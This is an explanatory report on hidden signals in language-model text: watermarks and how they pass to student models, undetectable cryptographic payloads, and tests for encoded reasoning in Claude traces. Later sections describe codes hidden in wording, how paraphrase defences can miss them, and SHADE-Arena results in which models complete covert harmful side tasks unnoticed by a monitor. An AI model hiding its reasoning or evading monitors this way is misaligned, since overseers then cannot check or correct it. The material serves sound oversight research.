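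*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a more systematic method for recovering a hidden trait from preference data. The paper first confirmed that student models trained on examples chosen with Aden-Ali and colleagues' score acquired the target trait more strongly than students trained on a random selection. SALVE then recovered written instructions that reflected hidden traits such as flattery or misalignment, even when the model that selected the data was different from the student.

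Gisler and colleagues suggest two safeguards that do not depend on reading the data. Developers can record which model wrote each text and test that model directly for unwanted traits. Both are easier when developers generate the data themselves than when they collect it from the internet.

The commenter who proposed the name "subtle generalization" worried most about signals that depend on a particular model, because a monitor built on a different model may not detect them. Such signals should spread to fewer models, but the models they affect are exactly the ones that receive them when models are trained on their own outputs.

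## Watermarked text and the models trained on it

A watermark is a hidden signal that a developer deliberately adds to a model's text to show later where it came from. The developer knows exactly which choices carry the signal, and can therefore measure how much of it reaches a model trained on the text. In the owl and paraphrase experiments, by contrast, nobody knew in advance which numbers or words would carry the teacher's preference.

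### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that marks text as the model writes it. Before each token, the software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a "green list", which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a "red list", which holds the rest. It then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token and draws the next token as usual. The split depends on the previous token, so "approved" may be green after "council" and red after "committee".

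Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ is 2. Suppose the model would write "approved" or "passed" with equal probability. If only "approved" is green, its probability rises to 88%. But if a red word has a probability of 99.9% and green words make up a quarter of the remaining probability, the model still writes the red word 99.7% of the time. The watermark therefore acts mainly where several words are likely. It does not take meaning into account, so it also affects choices between words with different meanings, such as "however" and "thus".

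Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. A writer who does not know the key should use green tokens for about a share γ of the text. If *G* of a text's *T* tokens are green, the excess in standard deviations is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

For 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, the expected number of green tokens is 50 and the standard deviation is √37.5, or about 6.1. If 90 tokens are green, *z* is about 6.5. Fewer than one text in a billion would have that many green tokens by chance.

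Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested a threshold of 4, which wrongly flags about three in 100,000 unwatermarked texts. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, that threshold caught 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages from a small open model. Most of the passages it missed were predictable, typically text the model had memorised.

### Watermarks that keep the model's probabilities

The green list makes some words more likely than the model would. Other methods change only the source of the randomness. In one that goes back to Scott Aaronson, the key and the last few tokens determine a number *R* between 0 and 1 for every candidate token. The software writes the token with the highest value of

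R^(1/p)

where *p* is the model's probability for that token. This is the same as choosing the lowest value of (−ln *R*)/*p*. If *R* behaves like a random number, these values behave like waiting times, and each token comes first with probability exactly *p*. Averaged over all possible keys, the model therefore chooses each token as often as before. But someone with the key will find that the chosen tokens have unusually high values of *R*.

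Commercial chatbots now use watermarks of this kind. In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic announced that future Claude models would use a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text to comply with the EU AI Act. Its example of a word choice that can carry the watermark is whether to describe cold weather as "overcast" or "grey". Other major developers have signed the same code of practice as Anthropic, so models trained on recent internet text will probably learn from a lot of watermarked writing.

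### What the student inherits

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues tested models trained on watermarked text. They had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with a green-list watermark (γ = 0.25, δ = 3). They then fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures in which 0% to 100% of the examples were watermarked. The fine-tuned models wrote without the watermark key or any special software, so any preference for green tokens had to come from their weights.

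The student did favour green tokens, and the researchers called watermarked text "radioactive" because it leaves this trace. How easily they could detect the trace depended on their access to the student. With open access, they fed it watermarked text and checked whether its prediction for each next token was green. With closed access, they could only send it prompts and score its answers. They also compared a tester who had kept the watermarked training examples with one who had to use new text from the same teacher.

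| Access to the student | Tester has the training examples | Share of training data with the watermark | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Closed | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Open | No | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Closed | No | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the student had never trained on the watermarked text. When many tokens are scored, even a small change in the student's writing can produce a tiny p-value. The open tests scored about 225,000 tokens, so a green share of 25.4% instead of 25% is enough for a p-value of 10⁻⁵.

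The tests also need to correct for text repeated from the prompt. When prompts contained watermarked text, a student could copy green phrases from them. Without a correction, the closed test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰ even for students that had never trained on watermarked text. The correction raised their average p-value to 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

The student learns a separate small bias for each context it saw in training rather than the key, because the green list after "the committee" can't be predicted from the list after "the council". Learning these biases should be harder when the list depends on more of the preceding tokens, since each context then appears less often. Gu, Li and colleagues confirmed this in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 640,000 watermarked passages from another copy of the model. The table gives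 the median p-value for a single 200-token passage, with δ = 2.

| Preceding tokens that determine the green list | Teacher with the watermark | Student |
|---|---|---|
| None (the list never changes) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| One | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |

A student can learn a fixed list of favored words almost perfectly, because it only has to use those words more often everywhere. When the list depended on the two preceding tokens, the watermark was just as clear in the teacher's text but barely detectable in a passage from the student. Related experiments suggested that more data and longer training would make the student's watermark clearer.

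A student model that has learned its teacher's watermark can also make the teacher appear to have written harmful text. Gu and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a less cautious model, on watermarked answers from a Llama 2 chat model that refused every harmful request in their test. The student gave harmful answers to 71% of the requests, and the median p-value for the teacher's watermark in those answers was 0.002. They concluded that a watermark should not be used as proof that a particular model wrote a text.

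### Students from other model families

The Llama experiments used related models, but the watermark's trace also passes between model families. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 1,200 student models for each of three watermark settings. The students came from 24 models in six families, including Llama, Gemma and SmolLM, and all learned from mathematical reasoning written by one Qwen-based DeepSeek model.

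Their closed test calculates how training on the student's text would change the weights of a separate, clean model, rather than counting favoured tokens. It does the same for new watermarked text that the teacher generates with the real key and with 999 decoy keys. After removing the changes that ordinary models' text would also cause, it checks whether the changes from the student's text are closest to those from the text made with the real key.

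With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this test identified 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token, and 45% when it depended on three. Counting favoured tokens identified 29% and 1.3% respectively. Most of the students that the test missed had learned little mathematics, but they could still carry the watermark. In the one-token setting, the test identified only 7% of the Gemma-2-2B students, while counting favoured tokens identified 88%.

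The owl numbers had little or no effect on student models from other families, because their effect depends on accidental links in a model's weights. A watermark doesn't depend on such links, because it is a pattern in which words follow which, and language models are trained to learn those patterns.

LoRA rank also affects the two kinds of signal differently. When students were trained on 10,000 number lists, their preferences for animals faded at high ranks. With the three-token watermark, Chang and colleagues detected 16% of students at rank 16 and 100% at rank 512. One likely reason is that a single direction in the activations can carry much of a preference for cats, while a watermark consists of many separate biases.

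The trace is also mostly limited to contexts like those in the training text. Chang and colleagues could usually detect it when they asked their student models for the same kind of mathematics, but hardly ever in ordinary conversation.

### Mixing, further training and rewording

Mixing unmarked text into the training data weakens the watermark's trace in the student model. With 1,900 training examples and a three-token watermark, Chang and colleagues' test did no better than chance when at most 10% of the examples were watermarked. It detected over 90% of student models when at least 75% were. The 2024 experiments could detect much smaller shares, but they used far more training text and a watermark that depended on only two tokens.

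Evidence is mixed on whether further training removes the trace of a watermark from a student model. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student again on conversations written by people, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, so the trace was weaker but still clear. Gu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary web text removed the learned watermark.

Chang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on unmarked science and programming solutions cut detection of the three-token watermark from at least 95% to 1%, the rate expected by chance. Further reinforcement learning left it at 93% or more. But the reinforcement learning changed the weights less than a tenth as much as the fine-tuning did, so this does not show that reinforcement learning in general preserves a watermark. Developers often store weights less precisely to save memory. Storing each weight in 8 bits hardly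 affected detection. Storing each in 4 bits cut detection from 95% to 79% or 25%, depending on the format, but also made the students much worse at mathematics.

They argue that the watermark remains in the weights after fine-tuning, even when it can no longer be detected in the student's text. With open access, they detected 95% of the students that had trained on science and programming. However, that test used the students' original training examples, and the researchers acknowledge that it shows only that the students still remembered them. On new prompts, the same method's detection rate fell by 41 to 87 percentage points.

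Watermarks can withstand a fair amount of editing. If all 1,000 tokens of a text are green and γ is one half, changing 200 of them in the most damaging way still leaves *z* at 6.3. Rewording removes a watermark more effectively because it replaces most of the word choices. Chang and colleagues had a Qwen model reword the teacher's traces before the students trained on them. The table shows the share of students they detected with the three-token watermark at a false-alarm rate of 5%, with 20 students per row.

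| Rewording of the training text | From the student's own text | From its predictions on the original text | From its predictions on the reworded text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate | 5% | 55% | 100% |
| Aggressive | 0% | 10% | 55% |

Moderate rewording hid the watermark from anyone who had only the student's text. Some traces remained, but finding them required the reworded training data, which the teacher's developer would not normally have. With the rewording, the students' accuracy in mathematics rose from about 69% to more than 77%.

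A watermark can reach a student that never sees the teacher's writing. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes marking the scores that a judge gives to a student's answers. The mark appeared in both the form of the student's answers and how it solved problems, and it remained detectable after further training. Changing how a student solves a problem changes the meaning of its answers, so a paraphrase could preserve that part of the mark.

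### Payloads that nobody can find without the key

A person without the key can sometimes detect a green-list watermark by querying the model. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) examines a test in which the model makes the same choice many times while the tester varies the words just before it and, separately, the rest of the prompt. If there is a watermark, some of the preceding words will push the choice in the same direction whatever the rest of the prompt contains. The test works only if the choice is uncertain, and a model's natural preference for certain word combinations can look just like a watermark.

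Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, asked whether a watermark could avoid leaving any evidence of this kind. They call a watermark undetectable if every efficient test *D* that lacks the key satisfies

|P(D flags watermarked text) − P(D flags ordinary text)| ≈ 0

More exactly, the difference must become negligible as the key gets longer, even if the tester can choose any prompts and adapt them to earlier answers. Christ and colleagues showed how to build such a watermark from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography already relies on the assumption that such functions exist.

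The basic idea is to replace the random numbers used in sampling with numbers that look random to anyone without the key. If an efficient test could distinguish the resulting text from ordinary text, it could also distinguish the keyed numbers from truly random ones, by generating text from each and testing it. The cryptography rules that out, so no such test can exist.

*Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024) extends the method to hide an arbitrary message in a model's answer. The text still needs enough free choices of wording to hold the message. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) describes watermarks that can survive changes to a fixed fraction of the text if its wording is unpredictable enough.

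A person or program without the key therefore cannot rule out a hidden payload by examining any practical number of text samples. But the guarantee covers only detection from the text. Someone who inspects the system that wrote the text could find the program that replaces the random numbers, and thorough rewording could destroy the payload even if no one had detected it.

### Could a student learn an undetectable signal?

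The same proof limits what a student could learn from such a payload. Suppose we train one student on text with the payload and another on ordinary text from the same teacher. If we could reliably tell the students apart without the key, then training a student and examining it would be an efficient test for the payload, which the proof rules out. The payload therefore cannot give the student a noticeable new trait. (If the teacher loves owls, its ordinary text may pass on that preference anyway.)

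A student could still memorise and repeat a passage, and someone with the key could then recognise the payload. But the student should not be able to add the watermark to new text, because it cannot predict keyed numbers it has never encountered.

The watermarks in use do not meet this standard, even when they preserve the model's probabilities for each token. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same few preceding tokens always produce the same keyed numbers. Those tokens seldom recur within one answer, but common phrases recur across thousands of answers, and each time the key favours the same next words, so a student model can learn the pattern. In the paper's experiments, three such watermarks passed from a DeepSeek model to a smaller Qwen student, where they were detected with p-values as low as 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. The tests used open access to the student and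 its own training examples, the conditions that make detection easiest.

The owl numbers do not meet the standard either, because training a copy of the model on them and asking the copy for its favourite animal is an efficient test that needs no key. Developers can look for other accidental signals by training a trial copy on new data and comparing its behaviour with the original's, but they may miss a trait they do not think to test.

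## Whether reasoning models hide work in their wording

A reasoning model reads its own trace as it writes, so it could be both the sender and the receiver of a hidden signal. Training mostly rewards the final answer, not whether a person can follow the steps. Alex Ray expected helpful quirks of wording to develop into a code under similar conditions. For example, a model might use a bulleted list when an intermediate result is even and a numbered list when it is odd, then rely on that choice several paragraphs later.

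Such a code would matter because developers read traces to check what a model is planning. A model usually needs to write out intermediate steps to do a long calculation. If it could encode those steps in its choice of wording instead of the plain meaning, it could reason at length while the text appeared to be about something else.

### How much survives a paraphrase

Lanham and colleagues, who introduced the term "encoded reasoning" in 2023, found that the exact phrasing of a model's reasoning made little difference to its answers on mathematics and logic problems. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), Roger and Greenblatt concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to be using a code for such problems, then measured how much hidden information could survive paraphrasing.

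They used programs to hide a random message of *n* bits in an answer, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the answer, and tried to recover the message. Suppose the message comes through intact a share *f* of the time and turns into random noise otherwise. The answer then carries, in bits,

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

A 4-bit message has 16 possible values. Recovering it one time in 16 is no better than guessing, so the formula gives 0 bits. Recovering it half the time gives about 1 bit, and recovering it every time gives 4 bits.

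Some of the methods hid many bits in an answer, but good paraphrasing almost always reduced this to less than 2 bits, or a little under 3 bits per kilobyte for an answer of about 750 bytes. By comparison, a small Llama 2 model's answers to the same mathematics questions had a total entropy of about 520 bits in 807 bytes, although much of that was uncertainty about what to say.

At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 40-kilobyte trace could still carry 120 bits, enough for several numbers. But if another model paraphrased the trace piece by piece as it appeared, later steps could use only about 3 hidden bits from each kilobyte. This figure applies only to the methods that Roger and Greenblatt tried. Their programs could do things that would be difficult for a language model, such as using a scheme set in advance, but a future model might find a code that survives paraphrasing better.

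### The test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In March 2025 Fabien Roger used paraphrasing to look for encoded reasoning in a commercial reasoning model. He took 10,000 traces in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved mathematics problems correctly, and had the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. He then fine-tuned one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, the next-word predictor from before its reasoning training, on the paraphrased traces and their answers. He fine-tuned a second copy on the original traces.

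Both copies then solved problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, writing their own traces from start to finish. If the original model had depended on a code in its wording, the copy trained on paraphrases could not have learned it and should have done worse.

The two copies' accuracies differed by only about 1.4 percentage points. Each was measured on 1,500 answers and had a standard error of about 1 point. Having a trace raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Models that Roger trained to leave the trace empty, or to fill it by counting from 1 to 3,000, did poorly, so the benefit came from the trace's content and not just the extra tokens. Smaller base models did much worse overall, but paraphrasing the traces made little difference for them either.

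In one published example of the paraphrasing, the model correctly works out that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and decides to double-check. The paraphrase replaces that decision with "This is wrong", which changes the meaning as well as the wording. But most of the equations reappear unchanged and in the same order, so the test shows little about codes that depend on which steps the model writes down, or in what order.

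A paraphraser that reads a whole trace may also consistently replace one convention with another. If it turned every numbered list into a bulleted one and vice versa, the choice of list style would still carry the signal. Sampling the paraphrases at random and asking for a standard style make this less likely. Roger also tried cutting the traces into chunks and having Claude paraphrase each chunk separately, which makes a consistent substitution harder.

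The copies trained on these chunked paraphrases did slightly worse. Chunking may have destroyed more of a code, but there are simpler explanations. The chunked traces had a less consistent style, which is harder to learn. Roger also removed about a tenth of the traces from the main comparison because paraphrasing had changed their length by more than 25%, but did not apply this filter to the chunked version.

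Deleting words at random was another way to damage a possible code. In one of the smaller models, training on traces with 5% of the words missing reduced accuracy slightly, and removing 20% reduced it much more. The losses were about the same whether the words were removed from original or paraphrased traces. Missing words make any text harder to learn from, so this experiment does little to settle whether the wording hides a code.

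### From a small gap to an upper limit

The paraphrasing could have left part of a code intact, so the gap of 1.4 points might understate how much the code contributed. In the discussion of the results, Roger judged from the paraphrases that they must have broken at least a fifth of any link between wording and later reasoning. If breaking a fifth of it costs 1.4 points, then breaking all of it should cost at most

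1.4 / 0.2 = 7 points

That is small compared with the 50 points or more that the traces added. But the estimate depends heavily on both numbers. If the paraphrases broke only a twentieth of the link, the limit would be 28 points. Given sampling error alone, the true gap could also be 3 points instead of the measured 1.4, which would raise the limit to 15.

The calculation also assumes that the loss grows in proportion to the damage. A code that repeated each message several times could lose a fifth of its signals and still work almost as well. Roger called the argument rough and added that a small part of the visible reasoning might account for most of the 50 points. He said he would be very concerned if a later model showed a gap of about 5 points, which would put the limit at 25.

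A more direct test would paraphrase each paragraph as soon as the model writes it, so that the model continues from the paraphrase instead of its own wording. Roger tried this briefly, but the result was inconclusive. Just asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%, so a further drop after paraphrasing could come from the same kind of distraction. Fine-tuning the model on traces that contain paraphrased blocks could make them familiar, but the model might then learn a version of the code that survives the paraphrasing.

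### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the training test for Claude Opus 4.6 and described it in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. This time the researchers used 11,000 mathematics traces and a newer paraphraser, based on Claude Sonnet 4, which copied large chunks of the original less often. They cut the user-visible part of each response down to its final answer, so that the copies could not learn the reasoning from an explanation there.

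The two copies had very similar scores on AIME 2025, a harder mathematics competition. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information Opus 4.6 uses in its traces on mathematics tasks. But AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so even with 16 attempts at each, chance could hide a gap of 2 or 3 points. By Roger's argument, hidden information could then contribute 10 to 15 points, or less if the newer paraphraser broke more than a fifth of the link.

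Anthropic got the same result with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, using 9,000 traces and an internal mathematics test. For both models, the traces came from a version saved before training finished. Anthropic expects that any encoded reasoning would emerge gradually, so most of it should have been present by then.

The models in these tests had little reason to hide anything. Mathematics problems involve no forbidden subjects, and Roger's traces had a generous length limit. Anthropic had also tried to keep the content of Opus 4.6's traces from affecting its rewards, although an error let the content affect them in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. A code is more likely where something discourages plain statements, as suggested in the argument about stating facts openly.

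Mathematics is still a sensible place to look because developers do a great deal of reinforcement learning on it and reasoning traces make a large difference to the results. Roger thought the experiments mostly ruled out the strong prediction that models would develop a lot of hidden reasoning even under mild length limits because English is so inefficient. Testing the same model with much shorter traces would show more about the case that worried Gwern Branwen.

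### What equal scores can conceal

Anwar and colleagues argue that the results of this kind of test are hard to interpret whether or not there is a gap. The paraphraser may leave the code in place, as it left most of the equations in Roger's examples. A paraphrase can also carry hidden information of its own, as the dolphin and eagle experiments showed.

The base model may also fail to learn the code from the original traces. Both copies would then lack it and get similar scores, even though the model that wrote the traces had relied on it. Roger argued that the copy trained on the original traces can't have missed much that was useful, because it did nearly as well as the model that wrote them.

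A gap could also appear without any code, because the paraphraser might drop a necessary step or write in a style that is harder for the base model to imitate. But in Chang and colleagues' experiments, the rewording that removed a watermark also made the students better at mathematics. If paraphrasing made Claude's traces easier to learn from, that gain could cancel out a loss from breaking a code.

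Researchers could check for this by teaching a model a code and then running the test on that model. If the test missed the code, its negative results for Claude would be weaker evidence.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose a different measure, which requires neither paraphrasing nor further training. They compare how much a trace helps the model suspected of using a code with how much it helps an outsider of similar ability that does not know the code. Each model answers a question with and without the trace, and has to respond immediately, with no further written reasoning. For each model,

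usable information = accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it

The steganographic gap is the suspected reader's usable information minus the outsider's. Dividing it by the suspected reader's usable information gives the share that the outsider cannot use:

normalised gap = 1 − (outsider's usable information / suspected reader's usable information)

Suppose a trace raises the suspected reader's accuracy from 40% to 70% and the outsider's from 40% to 50%. The suspected reader gains 30 points and the outsider gains 10. The gap is 20 of those 30 points, so the outsider cannot use two thirds of the information that helped the suspected reader.

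This avoids having to decide what counts as the plain meaning. The measure also doesn't depend on a trace looking suspicious, so it could detect a code that leaves the word probabilities unchanged. Researchers can replace accuracy with any score that suits their purpose, such as how often the reader finds a planted secret.

To test the measure, Anwar and colleagues trained models to track coin flips using code words for heads and tails. The normalised gap was as high as 0.92 when the outsider knew none of the code words, and about zero when the outsider was a copy of the suspected reader. They then trained a paraphraser to reduce the gap without changing the suspected reader's answers. The paraphraser almost eliminated the gap by making the traces more useful to the outsider, rather than by removing information from them.

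They also trained a small Qwen model on a version of the loan task. With the summaries, the suspected reader and the outsider both predicted the loan decision with about 88% accuracy. This was a gain of 11 points for the suspected reader and 22 for the outsider, which had started from a lower accuracy. The normalised gap was therefore 1 − 22/11 = −1. The summaries slanted the facts according to nationality, but any capable model could use their tone to predict the decision, so by this measure they contained no private code.

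### What choosing the outsider assumes

The comparison works only if the outsider understands the trace, apart from any code, as well as the suspected reader does, which is difficult to arrange. In the example above, if the trace contains a hard algebraic argument in ordinary language, an outsider that is worse at algebra could gain only 10 points even though nothing is hidden. Even an equally able outsider may be less familiar with how the suspected reader usually solves problems.

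A weak outsider can also make the gap too small. If it does badly without the trace, it has more room to improve from whatever it understands, as in the loan task. Matching the two models' accuracy without the trace reduces this problem, but they may still differ in how well they read the trace.

An outsider closely related to the suspected model has the opposite problem, because it may share the code. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write in a cipher. Outsiders based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5, perhaps because they could partly decode the traces. Stricter safeguards in GPT-5 might also explain the difference. If the outsider is a copy of the suspected model, the gap should be zero, however much information in the traces is hidden from people.

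Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several outsiders of different abilities. A gap that remains with very capable outsiders is better evidence of a code than one that disappears when the outsider improves. Developers could also use people as the outsiders, or models that approximate human understanding. The gap would then measure how much useful information people miss, which is what matters for human oversight. It would still include arguments that are too difficult for people to follow, as well as any code.

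When the researchers let the outsider reason about the coin-flip traces for longer, the gap shrank and the outsider worked out the code words more often. A brief test can therefore make a simple code look more secure than it is.

The size of the gap depends just as much on the question asked. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in some traces but left the numbers readable. Outsiders could still use the numbers to answer mathematics questions, so the gap was close to zero, and an auditor who asked only about the mathematics would have concluded that nothing was hidden. But the gap was large when the question was whether the model knew it was being tested, because outsiders often missed the remarks that showed this.

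A better outsider would do less to fix two other problems. A model could deliberately do badly in the test to make its usable information look smaller. A trace also gives a model more tokens to compute over, which might help the suspected reader more than the outsider even if the trace carries no extra information. Replacing the trace with irrelevant text of the same length would help measure this effect.

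### Odd wording in recent traces

Some recent reasoning traces are visibly strange. Anwar and colleagues reproduce one from OpenAI's o3 that is worded so unusually that they could not tell whether it was harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, the reasoning text is somewhat denser and contains more jargon than in earlier models. Belshaw (2026) reports that Anthropic also saw the model sometimes use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis during long training runs, then return to ordinary language when it replied to people.

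This could be how a private code begins, but it is weak evidence for one. Steganography is meant to look ordinary, and these traces attract attention. Invented jargon can also have a plain meaning that a careful reader could work out from how the model uses it. People often use abbreviations in private notes that they leave out of the finished report, and training that rewards only a model's answers does little to keep its notes readable.

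Odd words may also be leftovers from training, which strengthens useless quirks in successful traces along with the useful steps. Anwar and colleagues caution that strange text can be a harmless side effect of training and that encoded text can look normal.

Deleting the odd words, or replacing them with a plain translation, would help distinguish these explanations. If the words are leftovers, deleting them should make little difference to the answer. If they are shorthand, deleting them should make the answer worse, but translating them should not. If the model uses them as a code, even a good translation should remove some of the benefit. The replacement text would have to be familiar to the model, or it would distract the model as Roger's paraphrasing during inference did.

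The tables of contents in the system cards for Claude Fable 5 and its September successor, Fable 5.1, list no paraphrase test. The reassuring results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came from traces that Anthropic described as consistently understandable and written in ordinary language, so those results may not apply to a model with denser traces.

To reason in code, a model would also have to recover each hidden result, use it to work out the next one and hide that in turn. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) found that models learn to carry a given hidden message far more easily than they learn to use hidden messages to compute. Bright Liu's model, which learned to hide one bit and recover it, is therefore only weak evidence that a model could hide a long calculation.

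### Work that never reaches the trace

A model can also do its reasoning in its activations without writing it down, so the trace may contain neither an explanation nor a code hidden in the wording. The more reasoning a model can do this way, the less it needs such a code.

Anthropic's tests of covert behaviour seem to show omission of this kind. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and computer tasks, researchers tell a model to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. Claude Opus 4.5 referred to the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic could not tell whether Opus 4.6 had avoided the subject or mentioned it in a less suspicious way.

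Claude Mythos Preview showed the pattern more clearly. Its traces stayed on the ordinary task and did not explicitly name the side task, even when it had plenty of room to think. But under the stronger monitor, it still completed the side task unnoticed in only about 4% to 5% of attempts, compared with 0% to 3% for Opus 4.6 under the same monitor. The researchers told the models to hide the side task, so these figures measure what the models can do when instructed, not how often they would do it otherwise.

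A paraphrase test would not detect an omission, because a paraphrase cannot remove information that was never in the text. Anthropic says that even if Mythos Preview's traces contain no encoded reasoning, the model may not always write down what a monitor needs to know. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the newer model is among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what its reasoning shows and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.
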